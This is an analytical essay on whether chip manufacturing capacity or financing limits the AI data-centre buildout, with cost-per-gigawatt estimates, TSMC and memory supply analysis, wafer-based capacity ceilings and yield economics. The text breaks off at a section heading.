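# What limits the AI buildout: chip production or financing

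## What an AI buildout needs and what makes a constraint binding

The AI buildout is the construction of data centres for artificial intelligence, which are large buildings full of specialised processors and the power and cooling equipment they need. Companies use them to train AI models and to run those models for customers. Spending has grown very fast since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips*, published by the Washington think tank CNAS in May 2026, put the planned 2026 capital expenditure (capex, money spent on long-lived assets) of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at almost $700 billion. By August the managers of Nvidia, the leading seller of AI processors, expected capex of nearly $800 billion from the top five cloud companies in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027, according to StatementDog's transcript of their investor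 call, *輝達 (NVDA) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

Most of these companies would like to build even faster, but people disagree about what limits them. Factories can make only so many chips a year, sites with a working power connection are hard to find, and someone has to provide the money.

### The parts and the builders

The central component is the accelerator, a processor built for AI calculations and sold with its memory in the same package. Nvidia calls its accelerators GPUs, and Google calls its own TPUs. The chips exchange data constantly, so engineers pack them tightly into cabinets called racks and use network switches and cables to join the racks into one large machine. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, from the research group Epoch AI, explains that Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, around ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans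 cannot remove that much heat, so coolant has to flow through metal plates on the chips and pass the heat to water, which is cooled by chillers or cooling towers outside the building. Electricity comes from the grid, on-site gas turbines, or both, with diesel generators as backup.

Builders measure capacity in gigawatts because power determines the size of everything else. One gigawatt is about the average electricity demand of Seattle. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin rack is rated at 220 kilowatts, and the brokerage Bernstein calculated in June 2026 that a one-gigawatt site would hold about 3,557 of them (卜, *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*). Those racks would contain about 256,000 GPUs.

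A data center's capacity in gigawatts can mean either the power available to the computing equipment (IT power) or the power for the whole facility, including cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that facility power is 1.2 times IT power at a hyperscaler's site and 1.4 times elsewhere. Costs per gigawatt are often published without specifying which measure is used.

Hyperscalers are the very large cloud companies, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which can pay for much of their building from their own profits. But in June 2026 Epoch AI projected, in a summary on its page *AI data centers*, that the combined capex of these four and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Frontier labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic train the most capable models and mostly rent the computers they use. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) points out in *Financing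 the AI Buildout* that the labs have no public credit rating, so when they rent from a hyperscaler they are in effect renting its credit standing too. Neoclouds, of which CoreWeave is the best known, borrow to buy chips and rent them out. Site developers such as TeraWulf control land that already has permits and a large grid connection, and they construct the building and lease it to others.

Companies other than hyperscalers make up a large part of the market. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, of which $60.1 billion came from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Revenue from the second group was nearly three times what it had been a year earlier. If money runs short, it will probably do so among customers in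 this group first.

### What a gigawatt costs

Anthropic's expansion offers a rough guide to the debt needed per gigawatt, because the lenders' figures are public. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), investors committed $34.5 billion of debt for just over 1 GW of TPU systems and another $15.2 billion for buildings at five sites with 1.43 GW of IT power. That is about $10.6 billion of debt per gigawatt for the buildings, and about $45 billion per gigawatt for the buildings and TPU systems together.

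Developers also put some of their own money into a building, so its total cost is higher than its debt. Borrowing at the five sites ranged from $7.7 billion per gigawatt at Abernathy to $13.3 billion at River Bend. Van Nieuwerburgh puts borrowing on such physical assets at 70 to 80 percent of their value. If that holds here, $10.6 billion of debt per gigawatt implies buildings worth $13 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt. The figure for the TPUs may be slightly too high, since the $34.5 billion buys "more than" one gigawatt and nobody has published how much more.

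Epoch AI's database of data centres uses a second estimate, $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Van Nieuwerburgh prices a 200-megawatt campus at $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt, assuming that AI training hardware fills only 70 percent of it. Bernstein estimated $47.3 billion per gigawatt in June 2026. Its later estimate, reported in October by 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026), was $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion, depending on the make of accelerator.

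| Estimate, in billions of dollars per gigawatt | Chips, servers and network | Buildings and power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt raised for Anthropic (Epoch AI) | 34.5 | 10.6 | about 45 |
| Database model (Epoch AI) | 26 | 12 | 38 |
| 200-megawatt campus (Van Nieuwerburgh) | 28 | 13 | 41 |
| Bernstein, June 2026 (卜) | 32.3 | 15 | 47.3 |
| Bernstein, October 2026 (金融界) | not split | not split | 34.6 to 39.5 |

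The estimates disagree more than the table suggests. Bernstein's June figure is per gigawatt of total site power, 78 percent of which goes to the racks; per gigawatt of rack power, it would be about $61 billion. Much of the change in the estimates comes from memory. In June Bernstein put the memory and storage in one rack at $3.2 million, compared with about $2 million at older prices. Over 3,557 racks, that difference adds about $4.3 billion. By October it had cut its estimate for the whole rack from $9.1 million to $7.52 million, mainly because it had revised its expectations for memory prices and the amount of storage. Nvidia's figure in 2025 was $50 billion to $60 billion, well above Bernstein's $35 billion at the time, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025).

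A gigawatt costs about $45 billion, though that figure can shift by several billion within months. Part of the cost is due to scarcity, which makes it harder to tell what limits the buildout.

### When a limit binds

Writers on the AI buildout use "binding constraint" more loosely than economists do. Van Nieuwerburgh applies the term to electricity in many locations, and CNAS applies it to chip production in 2026.

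Suppose that a builder chooses how many gigawatts, Q, to complete in a given period. It can get chips for C gigawatts and sites with power for S gigawatts. It can raise F dollars, and each gigawatt costs k dollars. Its choice has to satisfy three conditions:

- Q ≤ C (chips)
- Q ≤ S (powered sites)
- kQ ≤ F (money)

As long as another gigawatt would earn more than it costs, the builder carries on until it hits the lowest of the three limits, so Q = min(C, S, F/k). That lowest limit is the binding constraint: loosening it would raise the amount built, and loosening the others would not. (If two limits tie, both have to move before Q does. And if the builder stops short of all three because it expects no customers for more, then none of them binds and the real limit is demand.)

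The shadow price of an input is what one more unit of it would be worth to the builder. Write V(Q) for the profit on Q gigawatts over their working life, after paying for them, and V′(Q) for the profit on the next gigawatt. Let c, s and f be the shadow prices of chips, sites and money. At the builder's best choice,

V′(Q) = c + s + k·f

and each shadow price is zero unless the builder has used up that input. The reason is simple enough. A developer with two empty sites gains nothing from a third, however much it paid for the first two. If chips alone bind, the whole of V′(Q) is the shadow price of chips. If money alone binds, f = V′(Q)/k, the profit from one more dollar of funding.

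Suppose an industry has chips for 10 GW, sites for 12 GW and $540 billion to spend, and each gigawatt costs $45 billion. (For scale, Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold as of 2025 would take about 30 GW.) The money would buy 12 GW, but there are chips for only 10, so chips are the binding constraint. Two gigawatts of sites stand empty and $90 billion goes unspent. If one more gigawatt would bring in $65 billion over its life, a profit of $20 billion, then the shadow price of chips is $20 billion per gigawatt, and the shadow prices of sites and money are zero.

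In this case, another $100 billion from investors would not add any capacity. Builders with spare cash would bid against one another for the same chips, and each would pay up to $20 billion extra rather than go without. The amount they pay above the cost of production is scarcity rent, which goes to the chip and memory makers.

If the bidding, or a jump in memory prices, pushes the cost to $60 billion per gigawatt, the same $540 billion buys only 9 GW. Finance becomes the binding constraint, and chips for one gigawatt go unsold. The industry is short of money even though lenders have not withdrawn any, because a shortage of chips has raised the cost of building. The profit on the next gigawatt also drops from $20 billion to $5 billion, so an extra dollar of funding earns about eight cents. Lenders may well respond to the lower profit by offering less than $540 billion next time.

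Chip supply is the binding constraint until the price reaches $54 billion per GW, which is the budget divided by the supply. Above that price, the budget binds and some chips go unsold, which should push the price back towards $54 billion. At that price the budget buys exactly 10 GW, and suppliers collect $90 billion more than before for the same hardware. The adjustment can take a while because long-term contracts cover much of the supply.

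The example treats C as fixed, which is a little too strict. For years AI companies got more chips by outbidding smartphone makers for space in the same factories, so more money brought more accelerators. CNAS finds that there is now less capacity left to gain this way, because AI already accounts for most of the demand for DRAM, the standard working memory of computers.

### What to look for

Nobody can observe a shadow price directly, but each kind of scarcity should leave traces in the market.

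| | Chips are scarce | Money is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Chip prices and rents | High or rising | Falling, as sellers look for buyers |
| Orders | Backlogs; suppliers ration customers | Customers cancel or postpone |
| Stocks | Everything sells | Chips go unsold |
| Suppliers' profits | High | Shrinking |
| Spreads (the extra interest that borrowers pay over government bonds) | Little changed | High |

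If powered sites were scarce, buyers would put delivered chips in storage and rents for finished data centers would rise.

Some of these signs are weaker than they look. NVIDIA reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter to October 2026, which fits the first column, but a company with few rivals can earn that without any shortage, and the margin was already 73.4 percent a year before. Backlogs can also mislead. During the chip shortage that followed the COVID-19 pandemic, customers placed duplicate orders to be sure of getting something, and manufacturers who built for those orders ended up with too much capacity. Near the $54 billion mark in the example, both columns would partly apply, since chips would be expensive and budgets exhausted. The test of which constraint binds is whether an additional loan leads to another gigawatt or only raises the price of the existing ones.

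The binding constraint can also differ between one firm and the industry. If a hyperscaler has $450 billion of the $540 billion and a neocloud has the other $90 billion, the neocloud can afford 2 GW at $45 billion per gigawatt. With another $45 billion in loans, it may well get a third gigawatt by outbidding the hyperscaler, which then gets one fewer. Money was the limit for the neocloud, but the industry as a whole still completes 10 GW.

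Epoch AI concludes from the Anthropic case that financing is unlikely to limit the leading labs in the near term, and nearly $50 billion of debt is good evidence that lenders were willing. But the borrowing relied on Anthropic, whose annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion to more than $47 billion between the end of 2025 and May 2026, and on promises by Broadcom and Google to absorb part of any loss. The case is weaker evidence about neoclouds without such backers. Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that many AI clouds and model makers were growing faster than their balance sheets and credit could support, as quoted in Constellation Research's *Nvidia projects $432 billion annual revenue run rate on Q2 surge*. The amount to be financed could also grow, because the platform behind the TPU loan aims to support more than 20 GW through 2028, according to Apollo (2026), the investment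 firm that led the deal. At the price of the first gigawatt, the equipment alone would cost about $690 billion.

The time frame matters as much. A new chip factory takes two to four years to build, according to CNAS, and the large data centres in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach their first gigawatt. Within a single year, C and S therefore hardly move, while F can change in a week. Over five years, the supply of chips depends on how much capacity manufacturers decide to build now, and that depends on how confident they are that customers will be able to pay later. Expected shortages elsewhere also affect chip supply, because a company that doubts it will have enough power orders fewer chips, and chipmakers then see less demand than there really is.

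A lack of financing can therefore limit the buildout in 2030 even while every buyer in 2026 is waiting for chips. Firm orders placed years ahead are one way to address this. Nvidia's supply commitments had reached $390 billion by its November 2026 report, up from $279 billion, and they leave Nvidia with much of the risk that its customers lose their funding before the chips arrive.

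## How AI chips are made and how fast output can grow

The chip limit in the example above, C, depends on a small number of factories, and much of what they can make in 2027 depends on decisions their owners made in 2024 or earlier. Nvidia and Google design accelerators, but other companies manufacture them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the processors and, by CNAS's count, roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the memory.

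### From order to shipment

A processor starts as a blank silicon wafer 300 millimetres across. Machines coat it with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto the film, and etch away or deposit material where the pattern allows. They repeat this for dozens of layers. On TSMC's N3 process, which makes the newest accelerators, the sequence has more than a thousand steps, and a wafer typically spends three to five months in the factory.

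The projection step is called lithography. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which a machine produces by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. Glass absorbs this light, so the machine steers it with mirrors. One exposure covers at most 26 by 33 millimetres (858 square millimetres), an area called the reticle limit. Accelerator designers have already reached this limit, so Nvidia's Rubin GPU joins two processor dies (pieces of silicon cut from the wafer), each about that size.

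Meanwhile, memory makers produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They process DRAM wafers, make vertical electrical connections through the silicon, grind the wafers thin and stack the dies. The whole process takes about six months. Each stack sits on a base die that controls it, and some base dies are logic chips from TSMC. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC chief executive C.C. Wei listed HBM base dies among the products that use N3, so making more HBM also increases demand for N3 wafers.

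Advanced packaging joins the parts. In CoWoS, TSMC's version, machines place the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin base layer with very fine wiring, then mount the assembly on a larger board. The materials expand at different rates when they heat up, so a large package can warp. Wei told investors in April that mechanical stress was a tough challenge, but that TSMC had a lot of experience with it.

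Manufacturers test the dies before packaging because one bad memory stack can spoil a package containing thousands of dollars' worth of good parts. They then test the finished package. Testing can also hold up shipments. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that some customers' products now needed more testers and that testers were in short supply.

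| Stage | Time for one batch | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 3 to 5 months | 2 to 3 years to build a factory, then 1 to 2 years to reach full output |
| HBM, including stacking | about 6 months | 2 years or more for a new factory |
| Advanced packaging | 1 to 2 months | months, if a building is ready |
| Testing | days to weeks | months, depending on deliveries of testers |

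The times for a new logic factory are TSMC's own. The others are typical for the industry and vary by product.

Factories make an accelerator's logic and memory at the same time, so it takes about seven to nine months to go from first wafer to shipment, and then has to be installed in a rack. A customer who wants more chips this quarter can only get them from wafers that someone else has already ordered.

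New capacity takes much longer. If TSMC approved a factory in December 2026, it would open between late 2028 and late 2029 and reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031. TSMC says it takes five to seven years to develop a new generation of manufacturing process, build the capacity for it and ramp up production.

Shortages of cheap parts can also delay a rack. Wei said in July that power-management chips were scarce because AI data centres need so many of them. These chips are made with decades-old processes, with features of 90 nanometres or more. Sensors were scarce too, but he saw no great shortage of other chips made with older processes.

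### Logic: a full factory and four new ones

According to CNAS, TSMC was using about 70 percent of its N3 capacity in early 2025, and close to or above 100 percent from late 2025. A factory can exceed 100 percent for a while by pushing machines beyond their planned output, for instance by delaying maintenance, but this leaves very little spare capacity. Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Google's seventh-generation TPU both depend on N3. TSMC reportedly turned down requests for more capacity from Nvidia and from Broadcom, which helps design Google's chips.

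TSMC has responded by changing how it expands. It used to stop adding capacity to a node once the node reached its planned level, and invest in the next one instead. But in April it announced three new N3 factories, and in October it added a fourth. The dates below are from the October 2026 investor call, as transcribed in Chinese by 张 (2026) in *台积电法说会*.

| New N3 factory | Start of volume production |
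|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | first half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional factory | first half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

The Arizona building is finished and TSMC is installing machines there. In April the company had promised production in the second half of 2027, so the new date is only slightly earlier. Little of this output will reach customers in 2027. A wafer started in Arizona in September 2027 would leave the factory around the start of 2028 and still need packaging. The first Tainan factory will help more, but if it takes one to two years to ramp up, it will not reach full output before 2028.

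TSMC is building on a larger scale than ever before across all its processes. In 张's transcript, Wei describes nearly 20 factories under construction, while the article's summary gives nearly 25 projects. The lower number fits Wei's breakdown of 13 factories for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan and five or six abroad, which makes 18 or 19. Wei also said that TSMC was looking at sites in Texas. It was in talks about using capacity at Terafab, the chip factory that Elon Musk plans to build, on condition that TSMC ran the plant.

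The newest process, N2, will grow fastest. TSMC expects its yearly N2 capacity to more than double in 2027. At a technology event earlier in 2026, it showed a chart with growth of around 70 percent a year from 2026 to 2028. When an analyst asked in July whether this still held, Wei said the number was now bigger.

Those figures seem hard to reconcile with TSMC's past growth. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, reported from the October call that total capacity had grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year. Part of the explanation is that a new process starts from a small base. N2 brought in 8 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 3 percent in the second. If it also accounted for 8 percent of capacity, doubling N2 capacity would add only 8 percent to the total. Its share of capacity is probably lower, because N2 wafers are the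 most expensive. Most of the capacity that TSMC adds from now on will be for advanced processes, so growth in total capacity is becoming a poorer guide to accelerator output.

TSMC has quicker ways to get more N3 wafers, but they all have limits. It is converting N5 machines to N3, which reduces the output of N5, an older process that is also busy. It moves work between N7, N5 and N3 where the machines can handle it, and it is trying to increase each factory's output. Wei also said on TSMC's April call that the company would close two old factories that use smaller wafers and use the space to support advanced production.

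When an analyst asked in April when TSMC could meet demand, Wei answered that a new factory takes two to three years and that he expected supply "to continue to be very tight". CNAS quotes him as saying that "supply can meet demand" only in 2027, but he did not say this. Jeff Su, the head of investor relations, had used nearly those words when he restated the analyst's question. TSMC had never promised relief in 2027, and its outlook had worsened somewhat by October, when it forecast a tighter 2027 than 2026, as 박 reports.

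In July one analyst suggested that demand for N3 and newer processes was 30 to 50 percent above supply and asked whether the gap might be much larger. TSMC declined to give a number, and Wei said only that the gap was "very big". In November 2025 he had said demand was about three times what TSMC could make, according to CNAS. Customers may ask for more than they need when they expect rationing, so neither figure reliably measures how many chips they would buy.

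### Taking wafers from phones

AI companies were able to expand much faster than TSMC because they started as small customers. For years, according to CNAS, phone makers used many more advanced wafers than AI companies did. AI companies could therefore get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, and TSMC did not need to build new capacity.

This only works until AI has most of the capacity. Suppose that AI starts with a share s₀ of the wafers, that its use of wafers multiplies by a each year, and that total capacity multiplies by g. After n years its share is

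sₙ = s₀ × (a/g)ⁿ

If AI starts with 5 percent of wafer capacity, its use triples every year, and capacity grows by 7 percent a year, AI's share reaches 14 percent after one year and 39 percent after two. After three years it would be 110 percent, which is impossible. Building capacity faster would only slightly delay this limit. If capacity grew by 25 percent a year, AI would use all of it after about three and a half years instead of three.

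The tripling in this example somewhat overstates how fast AI's use of wafers grows. CNAS finds that production of AI compute has grown more than threefold a year, but some of that growth comes from better chips, which get more calculations out of each wafer. If the number of wafers used for AI only doubles each year and capacity grows by 7 percent, AI chips take nearly five years to use up all the capacity. After that, AI output can grow only through added capacity and better chip designs.

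TSMC's revenue suggests that this change is under way. The company groups accelerators with server and PC processors and networking chips under "high-performance computing". The dollar amounts below are each group's share multiplied by total revenue.

| TSMC revenue in 2026 | First quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing | 61 percent, $21.9 billion | 68 percent, $31.8 billion |
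| Smartphones | 26 percent, $9.3 billion | 21 percent, $9.8 billion |
| Total | $35.9 billion | $46.7 billion |

Phones' share of TSMC's revenue fell by five percentage points in half a year, but their revenue in dollars rose slightly. The growth in computing came from additional or more expensive wafers. We can't tell from these figures how many wafers each group received, and the third quarter is also when phone makers prepare for their autumn models. But the figures don't look like the earlier pattern, in which AI grew by displacing phones.

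If all of TSMC's phone revenue in the third quarter had come from high-performance computing instead, revenue from high-performance computing would have been about 31 percent higher (21 divided by 68). That shift could happen only once, and the gain would be small for an industry used to growing several-fold. TSMC is also unlikely to make the shift, since CNAS reports that the company reserves capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, even at lower prices.

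Accelerators will still gain some N3 capacity as makers of expensive phones move to N2. Higher memory prices should also reduce phone sales, and analysts cited by CNAS expected the smartphone market to shrink by 13 percent in 2026. In April, however, Wei said that the weakness was mainly in cheaper devices and that high-end phones were doing better. High-end phones are the ones that use TSMC's newest processes, so the weaker market may free fewer N3 wafers than one would expect from a 13 percent decline.

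AI products also compete with one another for wafers. AI agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools, need more ordinary processors (CPUs) alongside the accelerators, and the same advanced factories make both. TSMC told investors in July that it was working with customers to balance the supply of wafers between the two types of chip.

### Packaging and lithography

Packaging was the first part of the chain to run short. It was the binding constraint on accelerators in 2023, according to CNAS. TSMC has expanded it a great deal since then. The company does not publish its CoWoS packaging capacity, but industry estimates put it at about 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, with reported plans for 200,000 in 2027 and 260,000 in 2028. Capacity would then grow 54 percent in 2027 and 30 percent in 2028.

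Packaging lines are quicker to add than chip fabrication lines because the wiring they make is much coarser than a chip's transistors, so they don't need EUV machines. They are also cheaper, with packaging, testing and mask-making together taking only 10 to 20 percent of TSMC's capital budget.

The easing that analysts saw in early 2026 did not last. In May CNAS quoted the research firm SemiAnalysis as calling CoWoS capacity "tight but easing", but CNAS also reported that a lack of CoWoS had led analysts to cut their forecast for Google's 2026 output from four million chips to three million. In July Wei said that packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed a rival technology from Intel, EMIB-T, because TSMC could sell more wafers if someone else packaged some of them. TSMC says it does not want to leave any business to others, so his welcoming a rival is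 fairly strong evidence of a shortage.

Packages are also getting bigger. TSMC now makes them with an area of up to five times the reticle limit and is developing versions of nine and fourteen times that limit, according to 张. About twelve square packages of the current maximum size fit on a round wafer, but only about three of the largest planned size would. Each large package holds more processors and memory, so computing power per wafer falls less than the number of packages does. It still falls because large rectangles leave more empty space at the edge of a round wafer. TSMC plans to reduce this waste with CoPoS, which uses rectangular panels instead of round wafers. In April Wei said the company was building a pilot line and expected production a couple of years later, which is too late to help in 2027.

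All new advanced logic factories need EUV lithography machines, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. ASML sold 48 in 2025 and plans to raise output by about 30 percent in 2027. An analyst on TSMC's July call said ASML had just announced more EUV capacity for 2028. Memory makers buy these machines too. Each machine takes months to install and adjust.

In July TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said the company did not foresee any bottlenecks to its expansion plans. In October he said equipment was in tight supply, though TSMC had prepared for this with its suppliers well in advance. The tight supply has not delayed the new N3 factories, whose start dates have held or improved, but it suggests that TSMC would have to wait for machines if it suddenly decided to build even more.

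ASML's next generation of machines, called high-NA EUV, will not change this soon. They can print finer patterns, but one exposure covers only half the usual area, so a processor die at today's reticle limit (the largest area one exposure can print) would need two exactly aligned exposures. TSMC plans to adopt these machines in 2030, when it expects them to be mature and cheap enough for mass production.

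### Memory

According to CNAS, a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers to make as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. HBM dies need room for the vertical connections and a very wide data link, and some stacks fail during assembly.

Suppose a factory makes 100 units of ordinary memory from 100 wafers, and HBM needs 3.5 times as many wafers per gigabyte. If the factory moves 20 wafers to HBM, it makes 80 units of ordinary memory and just under 6 of HBM. Its total output falls by 14 percent, although it processes as many wafers as before. Demand for accelerators can therefore cause a shortage of memory for laptops.

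As a result, some kinds of DRAM became more than seven times as expensive during 2025, and the price of flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, more than quadrupled. The analysts that CNAS cites expected these increases to shrink the PC market by 11 percent in 2026. Large AI companies were affected too. Meta said it would keep some older data centres in service longer because it could not get new servers fast enough.

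The direction of memory prices is less clear in 2026. Bernstein's June estimate for an Nvidia rack, discussed above, put memory costs well above their earlier level, but its October estimate was lower. In 张's transcript that month, however, TSMC still cited higher component prices as a problem for consumer devices and a reason for caution in its 2027 plans. Memory seems to have remained expensive through the year, though some of the most extreme forecasts did not come true.

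Memory is in short supply partly because manufacturers were losing money in 2023 and 2024 and cut investment in new factories just as AI demand was taking off. Progress in fitting more memory onto each wafer has also slowed over the past decade, according to CNAS. Manufacturers used to get much of their growth in output from denser chips, but now they need more factories to achieve the same increase.

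Those factories are on the way, but most will arrive late. By early 2026 the companies had announced the following plans:

- SK Hynix was starting up a new factory in Cheongju in 2026 and planned to open the first one at its much larger Yongin site in 2027.
- Micron expected the first wafers from a new factory in Idaho in mid-2027.
- Samsung planned to start its next large factory, in Pyeongtaek, in 2028.

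A factory that produces its first wafers in mid-2027 will contribute very little HBM that year, because the wafers take months to process and stack, and customers have to approve the product before they buy it in volume. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said the shortage could continue until 2030, and Micron's Sanjay Mehrotra expected supply to remain far below demand "for the foreseeable future". Both companies benefit when customers expect a long shortage and sign contracts early, but their construction schedules make a shortage believable for at least the next year.

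AI already accounts for most DRAM demand, but other buyers still use a lot of memory, and some of that supply can shift to AI if AI buyers pay enough. In the short run, memory is therefore a somewhat less strict limit than N3, but a more expensive one.

### From wafers to gigawatts

This estimate of the gigawatts all these wafers can supply treats every accelerator as an Nvidia Rubin GPU in a Vera Rubin rack. Several inputs are rough assumptions because TSMC and the memory makers do not publish capacity for each product.

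A rack draws 220 kilowatts and holds 72 GPUs, so each GPU, with its share of everything else in the rack, accounts for about 3.06 kilowatts. One gigawatt of computing equipment therefore needs about 327,000 GPUs. (The earlier figure of 256,000 was for a gigawatt of total site power.)

**Logic.** About 60 dies of the maximum size fit on a wafer. Each GPU needs two, and its share of the rack's CPUs and networking chips takes about as much silicon as one more die. If 42 of the 60 work, one wafer supplies 42/3 = 14 GPUs, and a gigawatt needs about 23,400 wafers.

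**Memory.** A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in eight stacks of twelve 3-gigabyte dies, or 96 dies in total. If a DRAM wafer provides about 340 dies that end up in working stacks, it supplies enough memory for about 3.5 GPUs, and a gigawatt of capacity needs about 93,500 wafers.

**Packaging.** Twelve packages fit on a CoWoS wafer. If 11 of them work, a gigawatt needs about 29,800 wafers.

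The next step is to estimate how many wafers are available in 2027:

- TSMC makes 150,000 N3 wafers a month on average, and half of them go to AI systems. Phones, PCs and other products take the rest.
- The world's DRAM factories process 2 million wafers a month, and a quarter of them become HBM.
- CoWoS capacity rises steadily from 130,000 to 200,000 wafers a month, so it averages 165,000.

| Stage | Wafers per gigawatt | Wafers available per month | Yearly ceiling |
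|---|---|---|---|
| N3 logic | 23,400 | 75,000 | 38 GW |
| HBM | 93,500 | 500,000 | 64 GW |
| CoWoS packaging | 29,800 | 165,000 | 67 GW |

Logic gives the lowest ceiling, at about 38 GW a year. At $45 billion per gigawatt, building that much would cost about $1.7 trillion.

The result depends heavily on how many N3 wafers go to AI chips. Filling all the packaging lines in this example with N3 chips would take about 130,000 N3 wafers a month, or 86 percent of the total, leaving very little for phones, PCs and cars. If AI chips received two-thirds of the total, the ceiling would be about 51 GW, still below the other two ceilings.

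Accelerators whose main processors don't use N3 wafers narrow the difference, though they also need CoWoS and HBM. Nvidia's previous generation, Blackwell, uses a version of N5, and some new designs use N2. If those processes supplied another 40,000 wafers a month, and each wafer supported as much power as an N3 wafer, the logic ceiling would rise to about 59 GW, and all three stages would be within 8 GW of one another. This may be why Wei described both wafers and packaging as serious shortages in the same call. When capacities are this close, a delay at one packaging site or a customer whose chips need unusually large packages can change which stage runs out first.

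The HBM estimate leaves out the ordinary memory attached to the CPUs. A Vera Rubin rack can hold about 54 terabytes of it, compared with about 21 terabytes of HBM. Because ordinary memory uses fewer wafers per gigabyte, those 54 terabytes need roughly three-quarters as many wafers as the HBM. At 38 GW a year, the two kinds together would take about 520,000 wafers a month, a quarter of the assumed world total. The factories could supply that, but it would leave less memory for other servers and consumer devices.

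Lithography is harder to compare because an EUV machine adds to capacity for many years. If each N3 wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, each HBM wafer needs five, and each machine makes between half a million and a million exposures a year, then one gigawatt of yearly output requires one to two machines. The 48 machines that ASML sold in 2025 could support an extra 24 to 48 GW a year if all of them went to AI. Many went to other uses, but even half of them would allow a large increase. In 2027, the lack of finished N3 factories is likely to limit output more than the number of EUV machines. Later in the decade, once those factories open, the machines could become the tighter limit.

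The 38 GW ceiling also applies to wafers that enter production in 2027, and many of the chips made from them will not be running in a data centre until 2028. Most of the accelerators that companies switch on in 2027 will come from wafers started between spring 2026 and spring 2027, when less capacity was available. On the same assumptions, the limit on what companies can switch on in 2027 is therefore lower than 38 GW.

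## Tacit process knowledge and the cost of additional capacity

The 38-gigawatt ceiling in the estimate above depends on how many N3 wafers TSMC can process in 2027. With enough money, a company can order more machines and hire builders for more factories, but the machines do not come with all the settings needed to make working chips. Engineers find those settings by running wafers, measuring what went wrong and trying again. Much of what they learn is what economists call tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. Few people have this knowledge, and training more takes a long time. If these people are the scarce input, the faster a company tries to add capacity, the more each extra unit costs.

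*Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996) describes chip factories of the 1990s, whose processes had more than a hundred steps, many based on "art and know-how rather than science". TSMC's N3 process has about ten times as many steps. Changing one step can upset another in ways nobody predicted, and engineers then have to work out which of hundreds of possible causes made a chip fail. One manager told the researchers that every new module, a group of related steps such as etching, "will have at least one major problem to solve". Some chips fail because a particle landed on them, but in a new process a more serious problem is steps that stray outside their physical tolerances, and engineers have to run experiments to find out which ones.

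### How defects become costs

The engineers' progress shows up in the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If defects fall at random, with D of them per square centimetre, a chip of area A has AD defects on average. The chance that it has none is

Y = exp(−AD)

If a wafer costs W and has room for N chips, each good chip costs (W/N) × exp(AD). The table's illustrative figures are a chip area of 8 square centimetres, room for 60 chips per wafer and a wafer cost of $20,000.

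| Defects per cm² | Yield | Good chips per wafer | Cost per good chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 67% | 40 | $500 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 27 | $740 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 12 | $1,650 |
| 0.4 | 4% | 2 or 3 | $8,200 |

Because chip area is in the exponent of the yield formula, defects raise the cost of accelerators far more than that of phone chips. When the defect density D rises from 0.1 to 0.2, a phone chip of one square centimetre becomes about 11 percent more expensive, while the large accelerator chip's cost more than doubles. The factory with twice the defects also needs 2.2 times as many wafers to produce the same number of working accelerators, so two companies could own identical buildings and machines and one would produce less than half as many as the other.

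Spare processors reduce this effect considerably. An accelerator repeats the same small processor many times, so its maker can switch off a faulty one and still sell the chip. Nvidia sold the H100, launched in 2022, with at most 132 of its 144 processors working. If half of all defects land where the chip has a spare, the area in which a defect ruins the chip falls from 8 to 4 square centimetres. A good chip then costs about $500 at a defect density of 0.1 and $740 at 0.2, or about 50% more. Real defects also tend to cluster, which leaves more chips undamaged than the formula predicts. The earlier estimate of 42 working dies out of 60 relies either on switching off faulty processors or on a defect density well below 0.1.

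Appleyard and colleagues calculated the cost of poor yields for eight processes used to make 4-megabit memory chips. They assumed that each wafer cost $1,000 to make, or about $15 per chip if every chip worked. One early producer's yields were so poor that each working chip cost almost $14 more than the best producer's. The gaps narrowed over the next three years but did not close. Entering the market late was even more expensive than having poor yields, because memory prices fell so quickly after each launch. Chipmakers therefore have good reason to start production before they fully understand a process.

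### Learning curves

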